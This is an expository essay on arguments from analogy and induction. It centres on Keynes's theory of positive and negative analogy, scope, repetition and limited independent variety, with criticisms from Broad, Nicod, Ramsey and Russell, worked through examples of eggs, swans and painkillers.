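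A small case shows why similarity should help. Suppose that we describe both things by the same ten features and that the inferred property depends entirely on two of them. We have no idea which two, so we treat every pair as equally likely. The source matches the target on nine features. The chance that the first relevant feature is among those nine is 9 in 10. If it is, eight of the nine remaining features match, so the chance that the second relevant feature matches too is 8 in 9. Multiplying these gives 80%. The same calculation for other cases gives these results:

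| Features that match | One relevant | Two relevant | Three relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 62% | 47% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 22% | 8% |

These are the chances that the source matches the target on every relevant feature, which would guarantee the conclusion. The conclusion could also be true by luck, so its probability may be somewhat higher. The chances rise with resemblance in every column, as the textbooks say. Mill's 90% appears only where the inferred property depends on a single feature, and the chances fall quickly when it depends on several.

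The calculation works well for the swans because none of the three logical resemblances bears on forming groups. The description therefore contains no relevant features, so the assumption fails and similarity gives no support.

However, it does not deal with splitting. If we divide the one feature that fails to match into three, the source matches on nine features out of twelve, and the 90% in the first column becomes 75%. Treating all features as equally likely to matter makes sense only if we have divided them up sensibly. Russell himself concludes, plausibly, that the usefulness of similarity seems to rest on very basic assumptions about how we represent things. A chemist describing a new compound will mention its melting point but not the shelf it stands on, because melting points have helped to predict other properties in the past. Her description therefore contains much knowledge about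 relevance before anyone starts counting.

Russell also reports that his predictions closely fit the psychologist Roger Shepard's data on how people and animals generalise to things of varying similarity. The fit suggests that both reason roughly as they should if they don't know which features matter. It is weaker evidence that their descriptions contain the right features, because the data measure how readily they generalise, not how often they are right.

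### What a judgement of relevance must supply

Davies and Russell set two requirements for the background knowledge behind an analogy. It must justify the conclusion about the target when combined with what we know about the source, but not on its own, or the source would be redundant. A determination rule, like the one about used cars, meets both. Davies gives a simpler example, in which either all cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge have to pay a toll or none do. Someone who knows this still doesn't know whether there is a toll, but can find out by watching one car. The inference to a second car on the same route is just as good whether or not the two cars also share a make, colour and year.

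The philosopher of science John Norton goes further and denies that any general principle supports arguments by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks each one depends on particular facts about the target, discovered case by case. The encyclopedia objects that the source would then be dispensable in principle, which it is not when we rely on a determination rule. In the bridge example, the rule doesn't settle the toll until we observe a car. Norton still seems right that such rules are themselves facts about a subject, since we learn that tolls depend on the route by investigating tolls, not resemblance in general.

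Few people arguing by analogy have a complete rule of this sort. They can still ask which of the listed features affect the inferred property, how much each one matters, and whether two of them are the same influence. The answers would settle whether the moon's lack of air and lack of water count as one difference or two. If animals needed air only because liquid water cannot last without it, the lack of air would add nothing once we knew there was no water. But animals also need air to breathe, so the lack of air is a further obstacle to their living there.

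Mill's condition, which excludes resemblances known to be irrelevant, already contains part of this. It rules out the resemblances in the examples of the swans and the boy called Skippy, because we know they give no reason to expect the conclusion. The examples therefore refute the bare counting rule but not Mill's version of it.

His condition helps much less with resemblances whose relevance is unknown. Mill counts each of them as some evidence, so, oddly, a person can have more evidence for an analogy by knowing less. A pharmacist comparing two drugs would ignore the fact that both arrive in brown bottles, but someone who knew nothing about drugs or bottles would have to count it in favour of the analogy. Mill could reply that such a person also knows fewer of the drugs' other properties, which weakens the argument. But he gives no method for weighing this ignorance against the extra resemblance,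 and his condition does not determine how much any remaining resemblance should count.

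## Keynes on resemblance, difference and the variety of instances

Mill could not say how much a resemblance should count when nobody knows whether it matters. The economist John Maynard Keynes approached this problem differently in *A Treatise on Probability*. When an argument relies on one feature that all the known cases share, Keynes asks what else those cases have in common, because any of these other resemblances could be the real reason for the result.

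Keynes starts from Hume's eggs, which look alike but which we trust to taste alike only after many trials. Hume had challenged anyone to find a process of reasoning that draws one conclusion from a single instance and a different one from a hundred instances exactly like it. Keynes answers that Hume should have varied his trials, testing eggs from the town and the country, in January and in June. Hume might then have learned that two eggs can look the same although one is good and the other bad.

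Keynes agrees with Hume that a second instance adds nothing to the first if we know the two are exactly alike. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who later built a detailed system of inductive logic, held that every favourable instance makes the next one more probable. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, finds the two views incompatible. The conflict rarely matters in practice, because two eggs that fit the same description may still differ in ways nobody has recorded.

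According to Keynes, an argument about eggs relies on analogy in so far as it depends on the likeness of the eggs, and on *pure induction* in so far as it depends on their number.

### Sorting the properties

In the part of the book headed *Induction and Analogy*, Keynes writes a generalisation as g(φ, f), meaning that everything satisfying the condition φ also satisfies the conclusion f. In the example, φ could be "is an egg that looks like this" and f "tastes good". An instance is an egg that looks like this and tastes good. Keynes deals here only with generalisations that allow no exceptions, so a single egg that looks like this but tastes bad refutes the generalisation.

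He then sorts the properties of the examined instances:

- The *positive analogy* consists of the properties that all of them have.
- The *negative analogy* consists of the properties that some of them have and others lack.
- The *unessential resemblances*, written φ₁, are the part of the positive analogy that belongs to neither φ nor f.

Each of these can be *known* or *total*. The known positive analogy contains the shared properties we are aware of, and the total positive analogy contains all the shared properties, whether or not we are aware of them.

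If Hume bought all his eggs from one farm in January, the farm and the month are unessential resemblances. They are called unessential because the generalisation leaves them out, but the generalisation may be wrong. Perhaps the eggs tasted good because the January cold had kept them fresh.

### How much a generalisation asserts

Some generalisations are more probable than others before anyone has examined any instances. Keynes attributes this to their *scope*, meaning how much a generalisation requires in its condition and how much it asserts in its conclusion. A generalisation is more probable when its condition requires more and less probable when its conclusion asserts more.

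To see why, add a further requirement c to the condition, for instance that the egg is less than a week old. "All eggs that look like this taste good" is true only if it is true of the fresh eggs and of the old ones. Its probability is therefore

P(all) = P(all the fresh ones) × P(all the old ones, given all the fresh ones)

and this can't be higher than the first factor. Now add a further claim d to the conclusion, for instance that the eggs are equally nourishing. The larger claim is true only if all the eggs taste good and all of them also nourish equally, so it can't be more probable than the claim about taste alone. Putting the two results together,

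P[g(φc, f)] ≥ P[g(φ, f)] ≥ P[g(φ, fd)]

Suppose there is a 40% chance that all the fresh eggs taste good, and a 50% chance that all the old ones do if the fresh ones do. The generalisation that all the eggs taste good then has a probability of 20%. If there is a 30% chance that the eggs are also equally nourishing, given that they all taste good, the probability that both claims are true is only 6%. Keynes remarks that Hume kept his conclusion strong by expecting only the same taste and relish, and saying nothing about nourishment.

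Keynes multiplies the separate probabilities without the "given", which is correct only if the two statements are independent. The ordering holds even if they aren't. But it applies only when the condition or conclusion of one generalisation contains that of the other, so it can't rank the generalisation about eggs against one about swans.

A more probable generalisation is not always more useful, since someone holding an egg of unknown age can't apply the one about fresh eggs. In an argument by analogy, each resemblance between source and target can be added to the generalisation's condition without excluding the target. If a new drug shares five properties with morphine, the argument needs only the claim that every drug with those five properties relieves pain. This partly supports Mill's view that every resemblance helps. A further resemblance can't make the required generalisation less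 probable, although it may leave the probability unchanged.

### Perfect analogy

Keynes next describes the best evidence a generalisation could have, which he calls a *perfect analogy*. We know everything about the examined instances, all of them satisfy both φ and f, and they share nothing else. Further instances can't improve the argument because there are no unessential resemblances left to eliminate.

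Taken literally, a perfect analogy would be useless, because the condition of its generalisation would have to include every property the examined eggs share. One of those properties is being among the examined eggs, so the generalisation would apply to no other egg. We can draw a conclusion about a new egg only by treating some differences between it and the old ones as irrelevant.

Keynes thinks the principle that nature is uniform amounts to a general judgement that mere position in time and space makes no difference. On this principle, an egg exactly like those already tasted will taste the same tomorrow or in another kitchen.

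The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922), in *Critical Notices*, agreed with most of Keynes's theory but called this principle "a mere pious platitude". He argued that no two things differ only in date or place, because a different date or place always brings different surroundings, which may matter. In Keynes's advice about January and June, for example, June is worth trying because it is warmer than January, and we can't use the principle to decide whether warmth matters.

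Broad concludes that every generalisation depends on judgements about what is irrelevant. He says that at the outset, the only properties we positively know to be irrelevant are those in the known negative analogy. If eggs from town and country have both tasted good, we have some evidence that an egg needn't come from the country to taste good.

### Fourteen eggs

Suppose Hume records where he bought each egg, the month, what the hens ate and where he kept it. All his eggs look alike.

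| | Place | Month | Hens' feed | Storage | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs 1 to 12 | Country | January | Grain | Cool larder | Good |
| Egg 13 | Country | January | Grain | Cool larder | Good |
| Egg 14 | Town | June | Kitchen scraps | Cool larder | Good |

After twelve eggs there are four unessential resemblances: the country, January, grain and the cool larder. Good taste might require any one of them, or any combination, which makes 15 possibilities. Egg 13 rules out none of these. Egg 14 rules out the 14 that include any of the first three resemblances, which leaves only the cool larder. To test that possibility, Hume should next try an egg from a warm shelf.

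Here Keynes avoids one difficulty with counting resemblances. The unessential resemblances that remain after egg 14 are a subset of the earlier ones, so the evidence has improved whether we count the cold weather and the month as one resemblance or two.

The same difficulty arises if we compare egg 14 with an egg that differs from the first twelve only in having sat on a warm shelf. Egg 14 differs from the twelve in place, month and feed, while the other egg differs in storage, so neither set of differences contains the other. If warmth is by far the most likely thing to spoil an egg, testing the warm egg may be better even though it changes only one circumstance. Keynes says that a single instance which greatly reduces the unessential resemblances is worth more than many which reduce them less, but he gives no measure of "greatly". Pietsch observes that the theory remains almost entirely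 qualitative because properties are so hard to count, and suggests that this may be why scientists hardly use it.

Counting every possible predicate would not measure how much variety an egg adds. Two options in each of four columns make 16 kinds of egg, and by Watanabe's method the first twelve eggs, all of one kind, share 2¹⁵ predicates. Adding an egg of any other kind reduces this to 2¹⁴, whether it differs from the first twelve in one column or in all four. To say that egg 14 adds more variety than an egg differing only in its month, we have to decide which properties deserve weight.

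Egg 14 shows that an egg can taste good without the country, January or grain. But if kitchen scraps happened to make up for the heat of June, an egg from a grain-fed hen might still taste bad in June. And if egg 14 had tasted bad, it would have refuted the generalisation without showing which of the three changes was responsible. To find that out, Hume would have to change one circumstance at a time, as Mill's Method of Difference requires.

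### When the record is incomplete

Real records of instances are incomplete. If all fourteen hens belonged to one breed and Hume didn't notice, they would share more unessential resemblances than he knew of. He might also know that eight of the hens were brown but not know the colour of the others. Keynes calls a resemblance found in only some of the instances a *sub-analogy*, and he thinks it weakens the argument when we don't know that any of the others lack it.

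He gives three ways of strengthening an argument, each of which guards against a different danger:

| What to do | Danger it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the unessential resemblances known to be common to all the instances | The conclusion may depend on one of them as well as on φ | Try an egg from a warm shelf |
| Increase the known differences between the instances | All the instances may share something that nobody has noticed | Buy from many different farms |
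| Reduce the resemblances known in some instances and not known to be absent from any | One of them may turn out to be common to all | Ask what colour the other hens were |

As the last example shows, Hume can sometimes improve the argument by learning more about the eggs he has already eaten, without eating another. If we knew everything about the instances, only the first method, reducing the unessential resemblances, would matter. When our knowledge is incomplete, Keynes thinks it better to treat the second method, increasing the differences, as fundamental, since any reduction in the unessential resemblances also adds to the differences.

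### Negative analogy in a different sense

Many later writers use "negative analogy" differently from Keynes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the phrase to him but defines it as the accepted differences between source and target. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, also traces the phrase to Keynes and reports that in Hesse's theory a stronger negative analogy counts against the conclusion. In Keynes's account of generalisation, it counts in the conclusion's favour.

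Keynes first defines the negative analogy between two objects as the properties that one has and the other lacks, then extends the definition to larger sets. Whether such differences help or harm an argument depends on whether we already know that both objects have the inferred property.

Before Schaumann tested meperidine by pinching animals' tails, each of its differences from morphine, in origin and apparently in structure, was a reason to doubt that it would relieve pain.

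The pinch gave him a second instance of the generalisation that drugs that bend a mouse's tail relieve pain, at least at a high enough dose. The same two differences now supported this generalisation, as evidence that such a drug need not come from a poppy or have morphine's apparent structure.

Some of that support disappeared when Schaumann found the arrangement of atoms that the two drugs share. This was the second danger in the table, an unnoticed resemblance among all the instances. He could add the arrangement to the generalisation's condition. Keynes's result on scope implies that the narrower generalisation, about tail-bending drugs with this arrangement, is at least as probable as the one about all tail-bending drugs, but the narrower one does not cover drugs that lack the arrangement.

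The two senses of "negative analogy" are connected. If the target lacks a property that all the examined cases have, that property is one of their unessential resemblances, because it can't be part of φ, which the target satisfies, and it isn't the inferred property f. Later writers count such a difference against the analogy, and Keynes would also want to remove it, by finding a further case that lacks the property but still has f.

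An argument from a single source is especially weak in this respect. A single source has no other instance to differ from, so it has no negative analogy in Keynes's sense, and all its properties apart from φ and f are unessential resemblances. Reid knew of only one inhabited planet, so its air, water and distance from the sun could all have been requirements for life. Discovering life on a second planet, twice as far from the sun, would have strengthened his argument more than learning that Saturn has another moon.

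Varied sources can also make it less worrying that the target differs from one of them. If a third drug bends the tail but is synthetic, someone who knows only about morphine has to consider whether a painkiller of this sort must come from a plant. Knowing about meperidine, which is also synthetic, gives them good evidence that it need not.

In *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, Hesse discusses both situations. She thinks it reasonable for differences between two things to weaken an inference from one to the other. She also describes a series of instances that all share the same two properties, though each has its own peculiarity. If the target has the first property and none of the peculiarities, people usually think they may ignore those differences and expect the second property. Hesse showed that Carnap's earlier system could not justify either kind of inference. In that system, a known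 difference between the things compared leaves the inferred property no more probable than it was initially, however many properties they share.

Keynes also says that the success of a prediction usually depends less on the number of past cases than on how closely their circumstances resemble those of the new one. This resemblance is compatible with variety among the past cases. A person about to eat a town egg in June should want some of the earlier eggs to have come from towns in June, and should want those eggs to differ from one another in other ways.

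### Bacon's tables

Keynes credits Francis Bacon with being the first logician to recognise how much science depends on methodical analogy. In the *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon investigates heat using tables. The first lists hot things, including the sun's rays, boiling liquids and herbs that burn the tongue. The second lists things that resemble these but are not hot, such as the rays of the moon. Bacon then uses the tables to exclude properties that can't be the nature of heat.

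Keynes interprets the exclusions as a way of deciding which properties belong to the positive analogy and which to the negative. This fits the first table well, since boiling water is hot without shining, and so heat doesn't require light. The table's variety helps for the same reason that egg 14 does, although herbs that burn the tongue may share only the word "hot" with the sun.

The second table fits less well. Moonlight is not hot, so it isn't an instance of any generalisation about what hot things have in common and can't contribute to the negative analogy of a set of such instances. It shows instead that light can occur without heat.

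In Keynes's account, a case that satisfies a generalisation's condition but not its conclusion refutes it, as moonlight refutes the claim that all light is hot. A case weakens the generalisation somewhat if we know only that it satisfies part of the condition and lacks the conclusion. Keynes counts cases that lack both condition and conclusion as favourable, so moonlight would slightly support the claim that direct sunlight is hot. He is inclined to ignore cases that lack part of the condition but have part of the conclusion, though he admits the question is "a little perplexing".

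He also thinks Bacon overstated the importance of his discovery. The methods were new to logic, but people had always used them in science and daily life. Bacon exaggerated their precision, expected them to produce certainty and underestimated the value of repetition.

### What Mill overlooked

According to Keynes, Mill was pursuing the same line of thought. In Keynes's terms, the Method of Agreement aims to remove all the unessential resemblances between cases of an effect. Mill also valued variety above number, writing that one instance which eliminates a circumstance present in all the others is worth more than any number of instances that merely add to the count.

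Mill thought the number of instances mattered for only one reason. An effect can have several causes, so a few cases might agree in some circumstance by accident, and more cases make this less likely. Keynes considers this an advance on Bacon, but complains that Mill missed another reason for collecting instances. We seldom know everything about the instances we have, so a new one that seems just like the others may differ from them in a way we haven't noticed.

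Suppose that half of all hens eat grain. If good taste required grain, the chance that five eggs picked independently would all taste good would be at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. Five good eggs would therefore be substantial evidence that grain is unnecessary, even if Hume never thought to ask about feed. But if he bought all five from a farm where every hen has the same feed, the chance could be as high as 50%, and it would be no lower for fifty eggs. More instances help in this way only if the method of choosing them lets the unknown circumstances vary.

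Mill's remark about number is correct for the instances he had in mind. He was criticising people who add cases that differ only in ways "already recognised as immaterial", and Keynes agrees that such cases add nothing. But Mill was wrong to say that the plurality of causes is the *only* reason number matters.

Keynes objects more generally that Bacon and Mill both expected a good induction to give certainty. Mill says that "all swans are white" cannot have been a good induction, because it turned out to be false. Keynes replies that an induction claims only that its conclusion is probable on certain evidence, so the discovery of black swans doesn't show that the conclusion was unreasonable to believe beforehand. He blames the mistake partly on Mill's understanding of probability, and calls the *Logic*'s treatment of the subject "exceedingly bad".

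Even so, the old belief that all swans are white was not well supported. Europeans had seen many white swans, but nearly all in the same part of the world. Their shared location was an unessential resemblance, and a careful naturalist could have pointed this out before news of black swans arrived from Australia.

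## Keynes on repetition and the limited variety of nature

A naturalist who suspects that European swans are a poor sample can look at swans elsewhere. Often, though, nobody knows which differences to look for, so one can only collect more instances and hope that they differ in whatever matters. Keynes calls this the last resort of an advanced science, though people who know almost nothing may have to start with it.

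In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes argues that such repetition strengthens a generalisation only if something else has already given it some probability. He then tries to identify what that could be.

### What each repetition adds

Let g be the generalisation that all eggs that look like this taste good, and let p₀ be its initial probability. Someone tastes n such eggs and likes them all. If g is true, this was bound to happen. If g is false, it had some lower probability, q. The good eggs can therefore come about in two ways:

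- g is true and the eggs taste good, with probability p₀ × 1
- g is false and the eggs taste good anyway, with probability (1 − p₀) × q

The probability of g, given the eggs, is the first figure as a share of the total:

P(g | n good eggs) = p₀ / (p₀ + q(1 − p₀))

Suppose p₀ is 0.01 and, if g is false, each egg has a 0.8 chance of tasting good, whatever the others were like. After 20 good eggs, q is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115, and the probability of g is about 0.47. After 40, it is about 0.99. If p₀ were one in a million, the probability of g would still be below 0.01 after 40 good eggs and would take 80 to reach 0.98. If p₀ is zero, the probability of g stays at zero however many good eggs there are.

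Keynes also derives the result one instance at a time. The new probability of g is the old one divided by y, where y is the probability that this instance would turn out favourably, given all the earlier ones. The first egg has an 80.2% chance of tasting good, so a good one raises the probability of g from 1% to about 1.25%. An instance that was certain to be favourable has a y of 1, so it leaves the probability of g unchanged. For example, someone who has enjoyed one half of a boiled egg learns nothing about g by eating the other half.

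This proves the common belief that each success strengthens a doubtful principle, and the proof does not involve causes or laws of nature. But a probability can keep rising forever without becoming large.

### Two conditions for approaching certainty

Keynes states two conditions that together ensure that g approaches certainty as instances accumulate:

1. If g is false, the next instance always falls short of certainty by at least some fixed amount, however many favourable instances have come before it.
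2. The initial probability of g is finite.

Keynes calls a probability "finite" if it is higher than some definite number above zero. He needs this definition because he thinks many probabilities have no exact numerical value.

Keynes's example shows how demanding the first condition is. Repetition can support the claim that the sun will rise every morning for the next million years if the claim has some finite initial probability and if, were it false, there would be a finite chance of no sunrise tomorrow. But if the claim is false, the sun is far more likely to fail to rise on some distant morning than tomorrow. Tomorrow's sunrise is nearly certain whether or not the claim is true, so it adds almost no support.

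There is also good reason to doubt that the first condition usually holds, because a long run of good eggs is evidence that bad ones are rare. If g is false and every proportion of good eggs is equally likely at the outset, the chance that the next egg is good after n good ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1 as n grows. Keynes's first condition then fails, but the probability of g still approaches 1, though much more slowly, because q is 1/(n + 1) and shrinks to zero.

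In other cases the probability of g does not approach certainty. For example, if g is false, there may be an even chance that all the exceptions are somewhere the observer never goes. The table compares the three cases, all starting from a p₀ of 1%. In the last column, each instance has an 80% chance of being favourable if there are exceptions within the observer's reach.

| Favourable instances | 80% chance each if g is false | Every proportion equally likely if g is false | Even chance that all exceptions are out of reach |
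|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47% | 17.5% | 2% |
| 40 | 99% | 29% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 91% | 2% |

Keynes's first condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary, because q only has to shrink to zero. The last column represents Europeans counting white swans at home, who would learn more from one voyage to Australia than from another thousand local birds.

Keynes argues that, since predictable instances are useless, new ones help only by adding to the negative analogy, the ways in which the instances differ. His argument relies on the principle that no two things share all their properties. Broad (1944) calls it very obscure, and reports that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright tried to restate it. A coin that may have two heads poses a difficulty, because each toss that lands heads makes two heads more probable, even if nobody varies the tosses.

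Keynes could answer that the tosses do vary, in force and spin, and that a fair coin thrown exactly the same way every time would keep landing the same way up. This answer works for coins but not for radioactive atoms, if physicists are right that two atoms alike in every respect can decay at different times.

### Numbers ending in five and in seven

Keynes borrows two lists from the logician William Stanley Jevons. The numbers 5, 15, 35, 45, 65 and 95 all end in five and are all divisible by five. The numbers 7, 17, 37, 47, 67 and 97 all end in seven and are all prime. Every number ending in five is divisible by five, but not every number ending in seven is prime, since 27 is 3 × 9. Keynes argues that if the resemblances and the scope of the two conclusions are similar, the lists support their generalisations equally, because the support depends on the evidence and not on whether the generalisations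 are true.

He defends some Polish farmers on the same grounds. According to James Frazer's *The Golden Bough*, several bad harvests followed the introduction of iron ploughshares, so the farmers blamed the iron and went back to wooden ones. They were wrong about the iron, but Keynes thinks they reasoned as scientists do.

Keynes is right that a false conclusion can have good evidence, but Jevons's second list is not good evidence. It leaves out 27, 57, 77 and 87, the only numbers below 100 that end in seven and are not prime. A list that keeps only the successes will contain only successes whether or not the generalisation is true, so q equals 1 and, by Keynes's own formula, the six primes add no support. Someone who did not know how Jevons had chosen them could reasonably give them some weight until they tried 27 and found that it is not prime.

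Pierre de Fermat's formula for primes is a fairer example, because nobody picked out the successes. His formula, 2 to the power 2ᵃ, plus 1, gives the primes 5, 17, 257 and 65,537 when a is 1, 2, 3 and 4. When a is 5, it gives 4,294,967,297, which is not prime because it equals 641 × 6,700,417. Keynes thinks the early successes were still some reason to take the formula seriously. If he is right, p₀ cannot come only from a fact about the material world, since numbers are not material.

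### Why uniformity is not enough

Jevons assumed that any unexamined hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. Keynes rejects this because it leads to contradictions. If an unseen book had a 50% chance each of being entirely red, entirely blue and entirely green, the three probabilities would add up to 150%.

In *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, Broad (1920) had already argued that the laws of probability and the usual assumptions about equal chances cannot justify strong belief in any law, or even in a prediction a few steps ahead. He wrote that without some further proposition about nature, induction would be only "a guessing game" in which people had been surprisingly lucky.

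Keynes finds little help in the traditional principles that every event has a cause and that the same total cause always has the same effect. The whole state of the universe may never repeat itself, and we would not know if it did. In practice, people always argue from cases that are only partly alike.

Keynes does use the uniformity of nature for one purpose, to rule out mere differences of time and place as relevant. A sceptic may object that all the eggs anyone has tasted were tasted in the past, and that this might be essential to how they tasted. Keynes replies that we judge directly that mere position in time or space is irrelevant. A place can still be a useful sign of something that is relevant. In 1600 it was safe to say that swans in Europe were white, but their colour presumably depended on their ancestry, and a swan of the same stock would have been white anywhere.

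Scientists also make a stronger assumption, which Keynes calls the atomic character of natural law. They assume that the world consists of units that each have a separate and unvarying effect, and that the total result is a combination of those effects. If laws were *organic* instead, each whole would obey its own law, which nobody could work out from the laws of its parts. A drug's effect in one patient would be no guide to its effect in another patient of a slightly different weight. Prediction would be impossible even if every event had a cause and identical circumstances always had the same result.

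Chemists can now use the same laws of electrons and nuclei to explain table salt and the metal and poisonous gas that combine to form it. Chemistry looks organic at first because salt is nothing like either ingredient. Explaining them by such small particles fits Keynes's view that we usually take the material units to be small compared with what we can perceive. For mental events, he thinks we take the unit to be a whole individual consciousness.

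### Generator properties

Keynes explains p₀ by proposing that an object's countless visible properties all arise from a finite number of *generator properties*. For example, morphine relieves pain, slows breathing, causes constipation and narrows the pupils, and pharmacologists trace all four effects mainly to its action on one type of receptor. In Keynes's terms, these properties form a group because they have the same generator. Other properties may need two or more generators together.

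The assumption of limited variety gives a generalisation some chance of being true before anyone has counted instances. If drugs had only three generators, A, B and C, a visible property could arise from any one of them, any two or all three, which makes seven possibilities. If bending the tail requires A and B, and relieving pain requires only A, every drug that bends the tail also relieves pain. If relieving pain requires C, some drugs that bend the tail may not relieve pain.

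Keynes gives no figures, but we can calculate some by treating the seven possibilities as equally likely for each property. Of the 49 combinations, 19 make the generalisation true, so its initial probability is about 39%. If bending the tail requires just one generator, the generalisation has a 1 in 7 chance of being true. If it requires two, the chance is 3 in 7, and if it requires all three, the generalisation must be true. This agrees with Keynes's account of scope, since a stricter condition, which requires more generators, makes a generalisation more probable.

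Keynes calls the whole assumption the limitation of independent variety. It needs to hold only for the objects people generalise about, so some other things may be infinitely complex. He thinks it applies to numbers too, because all their properties follow from a limited number of laws.

In his 1922 review, Broad asked whether the generators add anything, since it might be enough to assume that the qualities people perceive tend to come in bundles. He seems right that the argument needs nothing hidden beneath the bundles. But the number of bundles must still be limited, because a mere tendency to bundle gives no reason to think that the chance of two qualities belonging together is finite.

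Jean Nicod, a French philosopher of the 1920s, found a more serious gap. *The Structure of Physical Individuals*, which restates Keynes's principle, credits Nicod with noticing that the number of basic properties must be less than some *given* finite number. The initial probability is 39% with three generators, but about 5.5% with ten, 0.3% with twenty, and about 3 in ten trillion with a hundred. By Keynes's own definition, a finite probability must exceed some figure that can be named, and someone who knows only that the number of generators is finite cannot name such a figure for p₀.

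Keynes's best reply is that the limit need only have some probability of being true. If there is a 1% chance that drugs have at most ten generators, the initial probability is at least 1% of 5.5%, or roughly 1 in 2,000. That is enough for his second condition, but he would have to explain where the 1% came from.

Keynes's first condition is no more secure. He infers that if the generalisation is false, the next instance's probability falls short of certainty by a finite amount. But even with a limited number of generators, nearly all drugs that bend the tail might happen to have the missing generator, with one exception in a billion.

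### When a property has several generators

In the account so far, each visible property has had only one possible set of generators. If a property can have more than one possible set, generalizing from it can be unsafe however few generators there are. For example, a drug might bend a mouse's tail by acting on opioid receptors or by cramping the muscle at the tail's base. Only the first would relieve pain, so nobody could safely conclude that all tail-bending drugs relieve pain.

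To support a universal generalisation, "all φ are f", Keynes therefore needs a finite probability that φ can arise in only one way. He says he does not know how anyone could establish this. Because it requires such a "seemingly arbitrary hypothesis", he suggests that we should usually make the weaker claim "it is probable that any given φ is f" instead of "it is probable that all φ are f".

If nine in ten tail-bending drugs act on the receptors and the tenth only cramps the muscle, the claim that all such drugs relieve pain is false, but the next one still has a 90% chance of relieving pain. A finite number of possible causes for a property is enough to support this weaker claim, and limited variety already ensures that.

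This matters little for an argument by analogy, because such an argument draws a conclusion about one target. Schaumann wanted to know about meperidine, not about every drug that bends a tail. Carnap later took a similar approach. In his system a universal law about infinitely many things has zero probability on any finite evidence, so he proposed judging laws by the probability that the next instance will fit.

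### Other people's minds

Keynes thinks that the argument from analogy for other people's consciousness largely avoids the problem of showing that two properties are connected. Each of us knows many cases where our own acts go with states of consciousness, and we infer that similar acts in other people go with similar states. In most inductions we observe only that two things occur together. Here, Keynes says, we know directly that our conscious states are at least sometimes causally connected with our acts, and we find it very hard to believe that some of those acts could have happened without them. The only remaining doubt is whether the same acts might have a different cause in other people. He suggests that this may explain why we feel so sure that other people exist.

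Hume would have denied that we have this direct knowledge. He pointed out in the *Enquiry* that a man whose arm has just become paralysed may try to move it and feel as able to as before. We learn from experience which of our efforts succeed, so our own case might also be one of effort and movement regularly occurring together. Keynes could reply that the man knows his decision caused him to try, even if he doesn't know that it would move his arm, but an observer sees only the movement.

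A second objection is that people can observe only their own cases from the inside. Keynes dismisses this as he does the objection that all observed instances are past, by judging the resemblance irrelevant. That judgement is less convincing here than it was for time. One person's cases all involve the same brain, body and upbringing, and any of these might matter. Other people's brains are very similar, which helps, but we learn this from anatomy, not by direct judgement.

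Keynes himself is less confident in an earlier chapter, where he suggests that belief in other people may require some small initial probability for animism, the idea that the things around us have minds.

### Supporting the assumption by experience

It is natural but seemingly circular to defend the assumption of limited variety by pointing to how regular the world has turned out to be, because the assumption was supposed to justify learning from experience. Keynes complains that Mill grounded induction on an argument of this kind and hardly hid it.

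Keynes avoids the circle by asking people only to give a finite initial probability to the assumption that variety is limited. Experience can then raise that probability in the same way that good eggs raise g. Suppose that it starts at 1%, and that every subject people investigate is bound to show regularities if variety is limited, but has a 50% chance of doing so if it isn't. After ten subjects have all shown regularities, the assumption has a probability of about 91%. With this higher probability, it can then support a conclusion about eggs.

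Broad agrees that the argument is not circular. He says that, on this account, much of our confidence in any one generalisation comes from the regularity people have found everywhere else.

In the last step, Keynes takes it for granted, as he admits in a note, that whatever supports the assumption also supports the conclusions that the assumption supports. But A can support B, and B can support C, without A supporting C. In Broad's example, a doctor is more likely than other men to have visited smallpox patients, and a man who visits them is more likely to catch smallpox. But doctors are usually vaccinated, so being a doctor need not make a man more likely to catch it.

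A sceptic can also question the 50% by supposing that variety is unlimited, but only in places and times nobody has examined. Such a world would look just as regular so far, and finding more regularity would not count against it, as in the last column of the table. Keynes would have to answer that time and place are irrelevant in themselves, but he says we have no adequate inductive reason to believe this.

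### How anyone could know it

Keynes's argument now depends on that first small probability. He suggests that we can see directly that limited variety holds for some kinds of thing once we understand their nature, much as someone who has seen yellow and understands the word "colour" knows that yellow is a colour. He does not think it is self-evident for every possible object, as an axiom of logic is. He thinks we know about causes in the same direct way. But he admits that he has given no "perfectly adequate reason" for his theory, and ends by hoping that our confidence comes from some valid principle that philosophers have not yet identified. Broad, who accepted nearly all of the argument up to this point, also considered it a mystery how we could know that variety is limited.

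Keynes held that probability is a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, which people can often see. Frank Ramsey, a younger Cambridge philosopher, disputed this in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He said that he could not see these relations and suspected that nobody else could. He thought nobody pretends to be sure how probable one statement makes another, even when the statements are as simple as "this is red" and "that is blue". Ramsey took probabilities to be degrees of belief. The formula for repetition still works on that view, but a person who gives zero probability to the hypothesis that nature's variety is limited has made no logical mistake, and no experience will change their mind.

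Keynes gave way on much of this when he reviewed Ramsey's papers in 1931, but not on induction. Ramsey had defended induction as a habit that generally leads to true opinions. Keynes answered that calling induction a useful habit did not get to the bottom of it. His objection seems fair, since all the evidence that the habit works comes from the past.

### Russell's objection

Bertrand Russell objected to the content of the assumption of limited variety. *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism* (2021) traces a crucial change in his views on induction, which led to his *Human Knowledge* (1948), to his engagement with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In that book, Russell treats limited variety together with the older doctrine of natural kinds, which says that things fall into sorts, such as cats, whose members share many properties. He grants that this helps with rough generalisations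 like "dogs bark". But species shade into one another as they evolve, and physicists have replaced the old list of kinds with laws about structure. He therefore considers the doctrine a temporary stage in the growth of science, and too arbitrary to be one of its foundations.

Keynes's defenders can answer that he never meant his generators to be kinds such as cats and dogs. Physicists explain an enormous variety of materials by a few types of particle, and every electron is exactly like every other, which looks much like limited variety at a deeper level. Russell could reply that physicists discovered this by induction, so it cannot be what made their inductions reasonable. Keynes can answer with his argument about circularity, provided once again that the assumption of limited variety had some probability to begin with.

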